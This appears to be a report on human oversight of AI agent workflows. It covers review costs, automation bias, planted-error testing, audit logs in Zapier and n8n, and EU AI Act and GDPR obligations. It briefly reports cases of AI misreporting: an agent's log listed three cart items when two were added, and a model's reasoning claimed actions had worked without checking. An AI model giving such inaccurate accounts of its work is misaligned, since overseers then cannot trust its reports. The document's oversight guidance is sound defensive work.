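The same holds in the shop. If 59 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 94.1% of all proposals. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and rejects nothing else approves 96.5%, and one who never reads the proposals approves 100%. The first two rates differ by only 2.4 points, so the shop can't tell from the approval rate which reviewer it has unless it already knows the error rate.

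Anthropic's better evidence is that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they evidently read some requests. But a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one.

An approval rate also leaves out the requests that people have stopped receiving. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point used the mode that skips approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Even a long record of approvals from one person doesn't establish trust. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up reading the details because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information.

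### What 1,000 reviews would cost the shop

As an illustration, suppose 59 of the 1,000 requests contain an error, as they would if three independent model steps were each right 98% of the time. Suppose also that a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each request and catches 60% of the errors, which is optimistic compared with most of the experiments above.

| | Review all 1,000 | Review the largest 100 |
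|---|---|---|
| Time | 8.3 hours | 50 minutes |
| Errors the reviewer meets | 59 | About 6 |
| Errors stopped | About 35 | 3 or 4 |
| Errors that go through | About 24 | About 55 |

The right-hand column is calculated as if errors were unrelated to refund size. Reviewing the 100 largest refunds would then catch no more errors than reviewing any other 100, but each error caught would save more money.

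Whether a review is worth doing depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the request contains an error
- *d*, the chance that the reviewer catches the error
- *L*, the average loss that catching an error avoids
- *c*, the cost of one review

Review pays when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. At a wage of $30 an hour, a 30-second review costs $0.25 (*c*). With *p* at 0.059 and *d* at 0.6, the break-even loss (*L*) is 0.25 ÷ (0.059 × 0.6), or about $7.

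*L* is an average over all the errors, and most of them don't cause a wrong payment, so it can fall below that figure even when a kettle costs $48. If one error in ten causes a wrong payment of $48 and the others cost nothing, *L* is $4.80. The shop would then spend $250 a month on review to save about $170.

The result depends heavily on *d*. If the shop's employee caught errors at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, the break-even loss would be about $31. At the 5% rate from late in a session, it would be about $85, so reviewing a $48 refund would lose money even if every error sent the full sum to the wrong person.

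Slower review can be worth the cost. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the fullest display took 17 seconds longer to read than the short description and raised the share of bad actions refused by 31 percentage points. At $30 an hour, the extra time costs 14 cents. At the shop's error rate, the fullest display therefore saves money if an average error costs more than about $8.

The rule treats a thousand errors that cost $50 each the same as 999 harmless errors and one that costs $50,000, though the single large loss could close a small shop. It also counts only the shop's losses. If a reply gives a stranger the address of a buyer who is hiding from him, the shop may lose one customer, but the buyer is in danger. The shop should require approval for such actions even when review costs more than the shop expects to lose from errors.

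This calculation also leaves out wrong refusals. The volunteers who saw the fullest display refused 14.2% of the good actions. At that rate, an employee would refuse about 133 of the 941 correct proposals, nearly four for every error stopped. The true figure is probably lower where bad proposals are rare, but a refusal should still lead to a second check before a rejection email goes out.

### Fewer gates, better chosen

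If people tire of approving actions, one remedy is to ask them less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a version of this on 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action separately. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

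The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the group that used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions still came back to them. Getting fewer requests didn't make people examine the remaining ones more closely, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

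Better selection raises *p* for the requests that reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends fixed rules that block some actions, allow others and send only the rest to a reviewer. The paper doesn't test this design pattern. The shop's seven automatic rules already sort refund requests this way.

Disagreement between two models is a promising way to choose cases for human review. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) had experts check 100 claims that an automatic verifier accepted. Claims that a second model disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for a random selection. The gap is large, but the percentages are imprecise because the experts found only five errors in all.

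The judge model from the earlier example flagged 45 requests, of which 16 contained an extraction error. Reviewing only those 45 takes under 23 minutes, and because *p* is now 0.36, the break-even loss drops from $7 to about $1.20. The shop would still miss the four errors that the judge didn't flag.

Telling reviewers which cases are doubtful can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians read a model's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on three other models' ratings. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the signal from that of the accuracy figure.

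Models with similar average accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. A company choosing between two such models could save more by comparing how many cases each leaves for staff than by comparing their accuracy.

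### Showing the source beside the proposal

A reviewer needs to check a proposal against a source other than the model's own account. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, an agent had to add a pizza to an online shopping cart. Its log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. For the shop, this means showing the order record beside the customer's email in the approval request and highlighting the order number in both.

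A written explanation from the model is a poor substitute. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations help when they make checking the answer easy compared with doing the task alone. A highlighted order number does this, but a paragraph on why the refund is reasonable doesn't.

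A better display can also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and 12 participants found errors faster with it. Their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

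The shop could instead have the reviewer decide first, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. The employee would read the email and type in the order number before seeing the model's answer, and the workflow would compare the two. If the model had extracted 20471, the mismatch would show up even if the employee was tired. This takes longer than clicking a button, so it suits the few dozen flagged requests better than all 1,000.

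### Planted errors

The shop can measure how many errors its reviewer catches by adding refunds it knows are wrong to the queue and counting how many the reviewer refuses. The workflow has to stop these planted refunds from reaching the payment step, even if the reviewer approves them. Anthropic's study likewise put its testers in no danger, because it changed only the text of the request.

Planting a small number of errors gives a rough estimate of the share an employee catches. If the employee catches 12 out of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. That is precise enough to tell a working approval gate from one where the employee catches 5% of errors.

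Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, though the evidence is indirect. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. These samples are tiny and include different tasks, but if the effect is real, it fades too quickly for occasional planted errors to help attention much. The effect of feedback may last longer. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Some of that increase could be due to practice, since every participant who did the second round had received feedback.

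### Checking a random sample afterwards

Planted errors test only the reviewer. To estimate how many real errors get past the whole process, the shop can draw approved refunds at random and have someone who doesn't know the earlier decision check them thoroughly. The cardiology study did this with its 100 accepted claims. After weighting for how it had selected them, it estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with a range of 0.7% to 6.7%. Across 14,274 claims, that is about 450 errors that the automatic checks had passed.

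In the shop's example, review leaves about 24 errors among 965 approved requests. A random sample of 100 approved requests would contain two or three errors on average, but has roughly an 8% chance of containing none. One month with no errors in the sample is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate, and the shop should add up the results over several months.

The sample comes too late to stop a payment, so it is a poor safeguard for anything the shop can't reverse. It suits the small refunds that no longer go through a gate. Checking 50 requests a month at five minutes each takes just over four hours, half the time of full review. The sample also includes refunds that no rule flagged, so it can catch kinds of error nobody thought to write a rule for.

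## What does an audit trail have to record, and what does the law require?

Checking old refunds can show the shop that it paid a wrong one. To find out why, the shop needs records from the time of the payment.

In the earlier example, a customer with two $48.00 kettles emailed the shop both order numbers, 20417 and 20533, and said the second kettle leaked. An agent step asked to refund order 20417, an employee approved, and the shop paid. A week later the first kettle broke too, and the shop refused her claim because its system listed order 20417 as already refunded. Ten weeks after the refund, she complained to a consumer body, which asked the shop what had happened.

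Several explanations fit the shop's books. The customer may have mixed up her order numbers. The model may have picked the wrong order number, perhaps because someone had rewritten its instructions the day before. An earlier step may have cut off the end of her email, or the employee may have approved the refund without seeing the email. In every case, the run was marked successful and the customer received $48.00.

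### Four records

An audit trail combines four records, and each answers a different question about the kettle refund.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Run log | What went into and came out of each step of this run, and when? |
| Audit log | Who changed the workflow, its credentials or its settings, and when? |
| Model trace | What did the model receive, what did it answer, and which tools did it call? |
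| Approval record | Who allowed the payment, and what information did they have? |

The shop also has to be able to match the entries to each other. If all four records include the run's number, and the run log includes the payment number, an employee can trace a line on a bank statement back to the email.

### Reconstructing the refund

The consumer body's question needs nine pieces of evidence.

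| Evidence | What the shop can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| Email as received | Whether the customer named the wrong order |
| Workflow version | Which instructions, rules and tools applied that day |
| Model and exact version | Whether the error began with a model update |
| Full prompt | Whether the model received the whole email |
| Model's answer | Whether the model chose 20417 or a later step changed the number |
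| Tool call | Which refund the model requested, whatever it wrote in its message |
| Results of the checks | Whether the rules ran, and why the request went to a person |
| Approver and the request they saw | Whether the employee could have noticed the mistake |
| Payment number | Whether the money left, and which payment belongs to this run |

The prompt and the answer are most useful together. If the shop has only the answer, it knows that the model chose 20417 but not whether the prompt included the sentence about the second kettle. If that sentence was missing, the builder has to repair the step that shortens emails; otherwise, the builder has to repair the agent's instructions.

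The shop should record checks that passed as well as checks that failed. Otherwise, a missing result could mean either that the check found nothing or that it never ran. In the personal-assistant system that Wu documented, eight checks crashed and the jobs continued without them.

For the approval, the shop has to record the employee's name, the time and a copy of the request as the employee saw it. The name and time show only that someone clicked, and an employee who saw only the order number and the sum couldn't have caught the error.

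### What Zapier and n8n keep

Zapier keeps run history for 29 to 69 days. Enterprise customers can instead choose a period of seven to 30 days. The kettle complaint comes 70 days after the refund, when the run log is already gone.

Zapier's audit log goes back further, covering the past six months on Team accounts and the past 12 months on Enterprise accounts, according to Zapier. Each entry records what happened, who did it and when, and sometimes an IP address. The log includes new and published workflow versions, changes of owner, new and shared app connections, and reviewers' approvals and refusals in Human in the Loop.

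Because the retention periods differ, after ten weeks the shop can still prove which employee approved a refund, but the run data that the employee saw is gone. The audit log doesn't replace that data, since the fields Zapier lists for its events identify the person and the workflow, not the contents of the request. Similarly, a "version published" entry gives the date of a change but not the old and new prompts, so the shop also needs the saved versions.

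n8n's *Manage your data* sets two limits for customers of its hosted service, a maximum age and a maximum number of runs, and deletes the oldest runs when they reach either one. The second limit can matter more than it seems. The Enterprise plan has no time limit, but it stores at most 50,000 runs. One scheduled workflow that runs every minute produces 43,200 in 30 days, which would push the shop's refunds out of the log after about 34 days.

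Firms that host n8n themselves can choose how long to keep run records and how many to keep. n8n's *Executions* lists defaults of 336 hours (14 days) and 10,000 runs. n8n's separate record of who did what depends on log streaming, which sends events to another system as they happen. Only Enterprise customers can use log streaming, according to n8n's *Stream logs to external systems*.

| | Zapier | n8n |
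|---|---|---|
| Run history | 29–69 days; Enterprise can choose 7–30 | Starter: 7 days, 2,500 runs. Pro: 30 days, 25,000 runs. Enterprise: no time limit, 50,000 runs. Self-hosted: 14 days, 10,000 runs by default |
| Audit log | 6 months on Team, 12 on Enterprise | Streamed audit events, on Enterprise |
| Live export to another system | Enterprise | Enterprise |
| Named approver in the audit events | Yes, for Human in the Loop | No approval event listed |
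| Record of a new workflow version | Audit log entry | Streamed event, on Enterprise |

n8n's events include one for a workflow that waits and another for one that resumes, but none for an approval or a refusal. The shop would have to take the approver's identity from the run data, and the standard Slack links don't supply it. The events for a run also include the workflow's name and number but not its version. To find the version, an employee has to compare the time of the run with the times of the version changes.

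n8n suggests that customers stop saving successful runs once a data-heavy workflow is past testing. That saves storage, but it is poor advice for a workflow with model steps, because the platform counts a refund on the wrong order as a success. The shop would keep the runs that crashed and lose the ones that customers dispute.

People may discover these limits only when they look for an old run. In *Executions disappeared*, a thread on n8n's forum, a user named lukeluke reports losing several months of runs despite having set n8n to save them all. One reply says n8n keeps workflow version history for one day on Starter and five days on Pro. Those figures are unofficial, but if they are right, a small business on either plan could not look up the instructions its agent followed last week.

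Zapier lets customers export their run history and return to an earlier version of a Zap. A monthly export would have preserved the record of the kettle refund, as long as the shop made each export before the 29 days were up.

### What the platforms leave out about the model

A run log shows the input and output of a model step, as it does for any other step. The log can omit the exact model version if the builder selected only a general model name. It can also omit text that the platform adds to the builder's prompt, such as descriptions of an agent's tools.

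n8n's log streaming has events for a model's answer, a model error and a tool call. Zapier's audit log lists no event for a model call, though its Enterprise log streams also send events about runs. Before relying on either, the shop should send one test request and check whether it can find the full prompt and the model version in what arrives.

A company can also keep model traces in separate software such as Langfuse, which deletes nothing unless the customer sets a limit (Langfuse, *Data Retention*). On its hosted service, customers can look back 30 days, 90 days or three years, depending on the plan.

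The AI provider may not have a copy of a prompt that Zapier has deleted. Zapier reports in *Automation platform information* that it uses OpenAI's zero-retention option. This protects customers' data, but the shop probably can't get the deleted prompt from OpenAI.

A shop without an Enterprise plan can have the workflow write its own record to a database. The workflow should save the email, the prompt, the answer, the check results and the approval before the payment, then add the payment number afterwards. If it saved everything at the end, a run that failed just after paying would leave no record. If a record has no payment number, staff know to check whether the money went out.

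### Running the model again

If the shop still has the prompt but not the answer, it might send the same prompt to the same model again. The answer may differ, since outputs vary between runs, as n8n's *AI Security Monitoring* (2026) also warns. If the model picks the right kettle nine times out of ten, a single rerun will probably return 20533, wrongly suggesting that the model didn't cause the error. The provider may also have replaced the model by then.

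The original answer is therefore the only good evidence of what the model answered that day. The shop can still disconnect the refund tool and rerun the prompt 50 times to estimate how often the model makes this mistake and decide whether the workflow needs a new rule.

### Asking the model for its reasons

The shop could also ask the model why it chose order 20417. The reply might be, "The customer listed this order first." That may be true, but the model generates this explanation like any other text, without access to a record of the earlier calculation. The explanation would probably sound just as sensible if the real cause were something else.

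The reasoning a model writes before its answer has a similar weakness. In Advani's tests, one model's reasoning tended to include arguments that an action must have worked, when the model hadn't checked.

An explanation is still worth keeping because it suggests a test. The shop can swap the two order numbers in the email and run the prompt another 50 times. If the model now usually chooses 20533, the order of the numbers probably matters. If it still chooses 20417, the stated reason is wrong. Without this test, the audit trail should list the explanation as part of the model's output, not as the cause of the error.

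### Full logs and customers' privacy

The records that settle a dispute also contain the most private information. A full trace of the refund workflow includes the text of every customer's email, along with anything they mention about their health or family. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A company can't justify keeping every prompt forever just because a dispute might arise.

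n8n's answer for Enterprise customers is redaction, which hides run data from people who open a run. Staff can still see the names of the steps, their timing and whether they succeeded. According to n8n's *Redact execution data*, a person with the right permission can reveal the data of one run, and n8n logs who did so. It also logs attempts that it refuses.

Redaction covers a step's whole output, so the shop can't hide the customer's address and leave the order number visible. The redacted data stays in the database, where anyone with direct access can read it. Once redaction is on, n8n also removes the run data from streamed logs, so a company that turns on both redaction and log streaming to satisfy its auditors may have no prompts in its outside copy.

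Later steps in a redacted workflow still receive the full data. The shop could use one of these steps to save the prompt and answer in a separate data store that only two people can open, and let everyone else see the redacted run. Once the period for disputes has passed, it could delete the prompt and answer and keep the order number, the outcome, the approver and the payment number for its accounts.

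Another method replaces private text with a hash, a short code calculated from the text. Changing one character of the text changes the code, so if the shop stored a hash of the customer's email and she later produced the original, the shop could confirm that her copy matched the text the workflow received. Upstash's *Redact fields* describes a workflow product that displays hashes in place of private data. But hashes protect short values poorly. There are only 100,000 five-digit order numbers, so anyone could hash them all and find the match.

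Deleting the visible history may not immediately remove every copy. Zapier's *Data Retention/Deletion* (2026), a March disclosure that Zapier has since replaced, stated that run data could remain in backups for up to four months. A shop should check the current figure before promising customers that their data will be deleted.

### Protecting the records from changes

A log is weak evidence if the person it might embarrass can edit it. On a self-hosted server, a database administrator or an intruder could change a stored answer from 20417 to 20533.

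The simplest protection is to send each entry immediately to another system, where workflow builders don't have permission to edit or delete it. n8n's streamed events include one for a deleted run, so the other system would have a record of the deletion. A company that hosts n8n itself also has to set up streaming correctly. n8n warns that if several of its processes write to the same event file, they can corrupt the file and lose events.

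A company can make changes easier to detect by adding to each entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, the hash stored in entry 501 no longer matches. That person could recalculate all the later hashes, so the company should regularly send the latest one to someone outside, such as its accountant. Matching hashes show only that nobody changed an entry afterwards. They will still match if the workflow recorded the wrong approver in the first place.

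The payment service's own list of refunds is useful for checking the audit trail because the shop's workflow builders can't edit it. Each refund on that list should have a run, a trace and, where the rules require it, an approval. A refund without a run may mean someone has stolen the payment key.

### When the AI Act counts a workflow as high-risk

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on particular uses, so two workflows with the same steps can be subject to very different obligations. Suppose a company copies the shop's workflow but uses it for job applications that arrive by email. A model extracts each applicant's experience and gives a score, and a branch sends interview invitations to the top 20.

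An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its use is listed in Annex III. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* summarises that list as including biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education. The ranking workflow falls under recruitment, but kettle refunds aren't on the list.

The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only a narrow procedural task. A step that copies applicants' phone numbers into a database might qualify. The exemption doesn't cover profiling, which means automatically evaluating people's personal characteristics, so a workflow that scores applicants on their experience almost certainly doesn't qualify.

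A provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, has different duties from a deployer, which uses one in its work. A company that builds its own ranking workflow from n8n and a general-purpose model is probably both. The European Union now requires the provider of the original system to help such a new provider with documentation and technical access. That duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so the company should read its vendors' terms before it builds the workflow.

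### Logs, oversight and retention

Three articles of the Act matter most for the audit trail. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to three purposes, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* reproduces: identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after its release, and helping deployers monitor its operation. The article doesn't list the fields a recruitment system must record.

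*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions aren't enough when people and AI share a decision, because many failures come from how people delegate to the system and supervise it. In the ranking workflow, a log might show a score of 6.1 and a recruiter's click on "reject", but not whether she knew she was allowed to overrule the score. The paper's legal conclusion goes further than the wording of Article 12, which doesn't mention delegation. The practical point also applies to refunds, where a record of the click alone can't show that anyone reviewed the refund.

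Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. An approval step that shows only a score and an "approve" button would be hard to defend under Article 14.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to European Commission's *Article 26*, the company must:

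- follow the system's instructions for use
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities if using it as instructed may create a risk as defined in Article 79 of the Act
- keep the automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
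- tell applicants that a high-risk AI system is involved in the decision

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that companies often treat an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer, list the decisions that person may take and the events that require them to step in, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

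The six-month minimum is longer than Zapier keeps run history on any plan, and longer than n8n keeps it on Starter and Pro. A company that uses these plans to rank applicants has to copy its logs elsewhere. If it could have exported the logs before the vendor deleted them, it would have a weak case for claiming they were no longer under its control. On self-hosted n8n, it can extend the default retention period of 14 days, as long as it also raises the limit of 10,000 runs.

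### The new dates

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, moved the start of these duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. High-risk systems in regulated products have until August 2, 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

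A system in service before the date the Act's high-risk rules start to apply to it comes under those rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change.) An employer that starts its ranking workflow in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for years without having to meet the duties on logs and oversight. But workflows rarely stay unchanged. Adding a tool that sends rejections without review might well count as a significant change, and replacing the model might too.

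The employer would need to prove when the workflow went into service and what has changed since then. Zapier's audit log goes back 12 months at most, so by 2029 it would no longer show the launch. The employer should save the first published version and a dated list of later changes.

The shop has lighter duties for its refund workflow, some of which already apply. Every company that uses AI at work must take steps to help its staff understand it, though under the Omnibus it need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. The Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026, as COBALT notes. If a model answers customers' emails directly, these rules may require the shop to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system.

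### Decisions without a person

The GDPR applies alongside the AI Act and covers both workflows because they process personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

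The regulation's introduction gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example of a covered decision, so a workflow that rejects applicants by itself is very likely covered. A refused $48.00 refund is less clear. The sum is small, but if the customer has a legal right to the money, the refusal arguably has a legal effect. The shop can avoid most of the uncertainty by telling customers how to reach an employee who can reverse a refusal. This also helps the shop find mistaken refusals.

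Adding an approval gate doesn't automatically take a decision outside Article 22. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result, and they reject token involvement. If a recruiter approves 400 rejections in ten minutes, the approval record would show an average of 1.5 seconds for each, which would be evidence against the company.

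In the United States, the California Civil Rights Council's rules on automated decision systems in employment took effect on October 1, 2025. They cover software that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so they apply to a workflow that ranks applicants even if a recruiter chooses whom to interview. Employers are liable if such a system discriminates unlawfully, and they must keep the related data for at least four years.

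| | Refund workflow | Applicant ranking |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the AI Act | No | Yes |
| Automatic logs and human oversight under the Act | Not required | From December 2, 2027 |
| Minimum log retention under the Act | None | Six months |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Uncertain for refusals | Likely to apply if no person decides |
| California's employment rules | Don't apply | Four years of records |

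### A workflow that one employee built

An employee in the personnel department could build the ranking workflow in an afternoon without telling anyone. The company will normally still be responsible to the applicants, because the AI Act defines a deployer as the person or organisation under whose authority someone uses the system, and the employee used it to fill the company's vacancies. The company may discipline the employee, but that doesn't replace the missing logs or explain the rejections to the applicants.

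The company therefore needs to know that the workflow exists. On Zapier, administrators can see the runs of every workflow in the company's account and export a list of any member's workflows and app connections. They can't see workflows in an employee's private account. Zapier has a feature, domain capture, to bring employees into the company's account. It presumably identifies them by company email address, so it would miss anyone who signed up with a private one.

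Administrators can also block some workflows in advance. Zapier can restrict app connections to approved domains, which would stop an employee from connecting a private mailbox. It can also require an owner or senior administrator to approve a change. In n8n, a workflow review can prevent publication until someone approves the workflow. n8n's *Manage security policies* notes that switching the feature off also releases workflows still waiting for review. Few people should have permission to switch it off.

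An administrator who can see a workflow can't always read the data from its runs. With n8n's Enterprise redaction controls, a person can open a run's data only if they have access to every credential the workflow uses. This applies even to the owner of the installation, and even when redaction is off for that workflow. If an employee kept the workflow's mailbox login in a personal project, everyone else may be unable to open the run data.

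n8n treats a deleted credential as one that nobody can use, so deleting a departing employee's logins may also lock the runs that used them. Before the employee leaves, the company should name a new owner, move the credentials to a shared project and export the runs it needs. It can then replace the passwords and keys inside the existing credentials, which should cut off the former employee without making the old runs unreadable.
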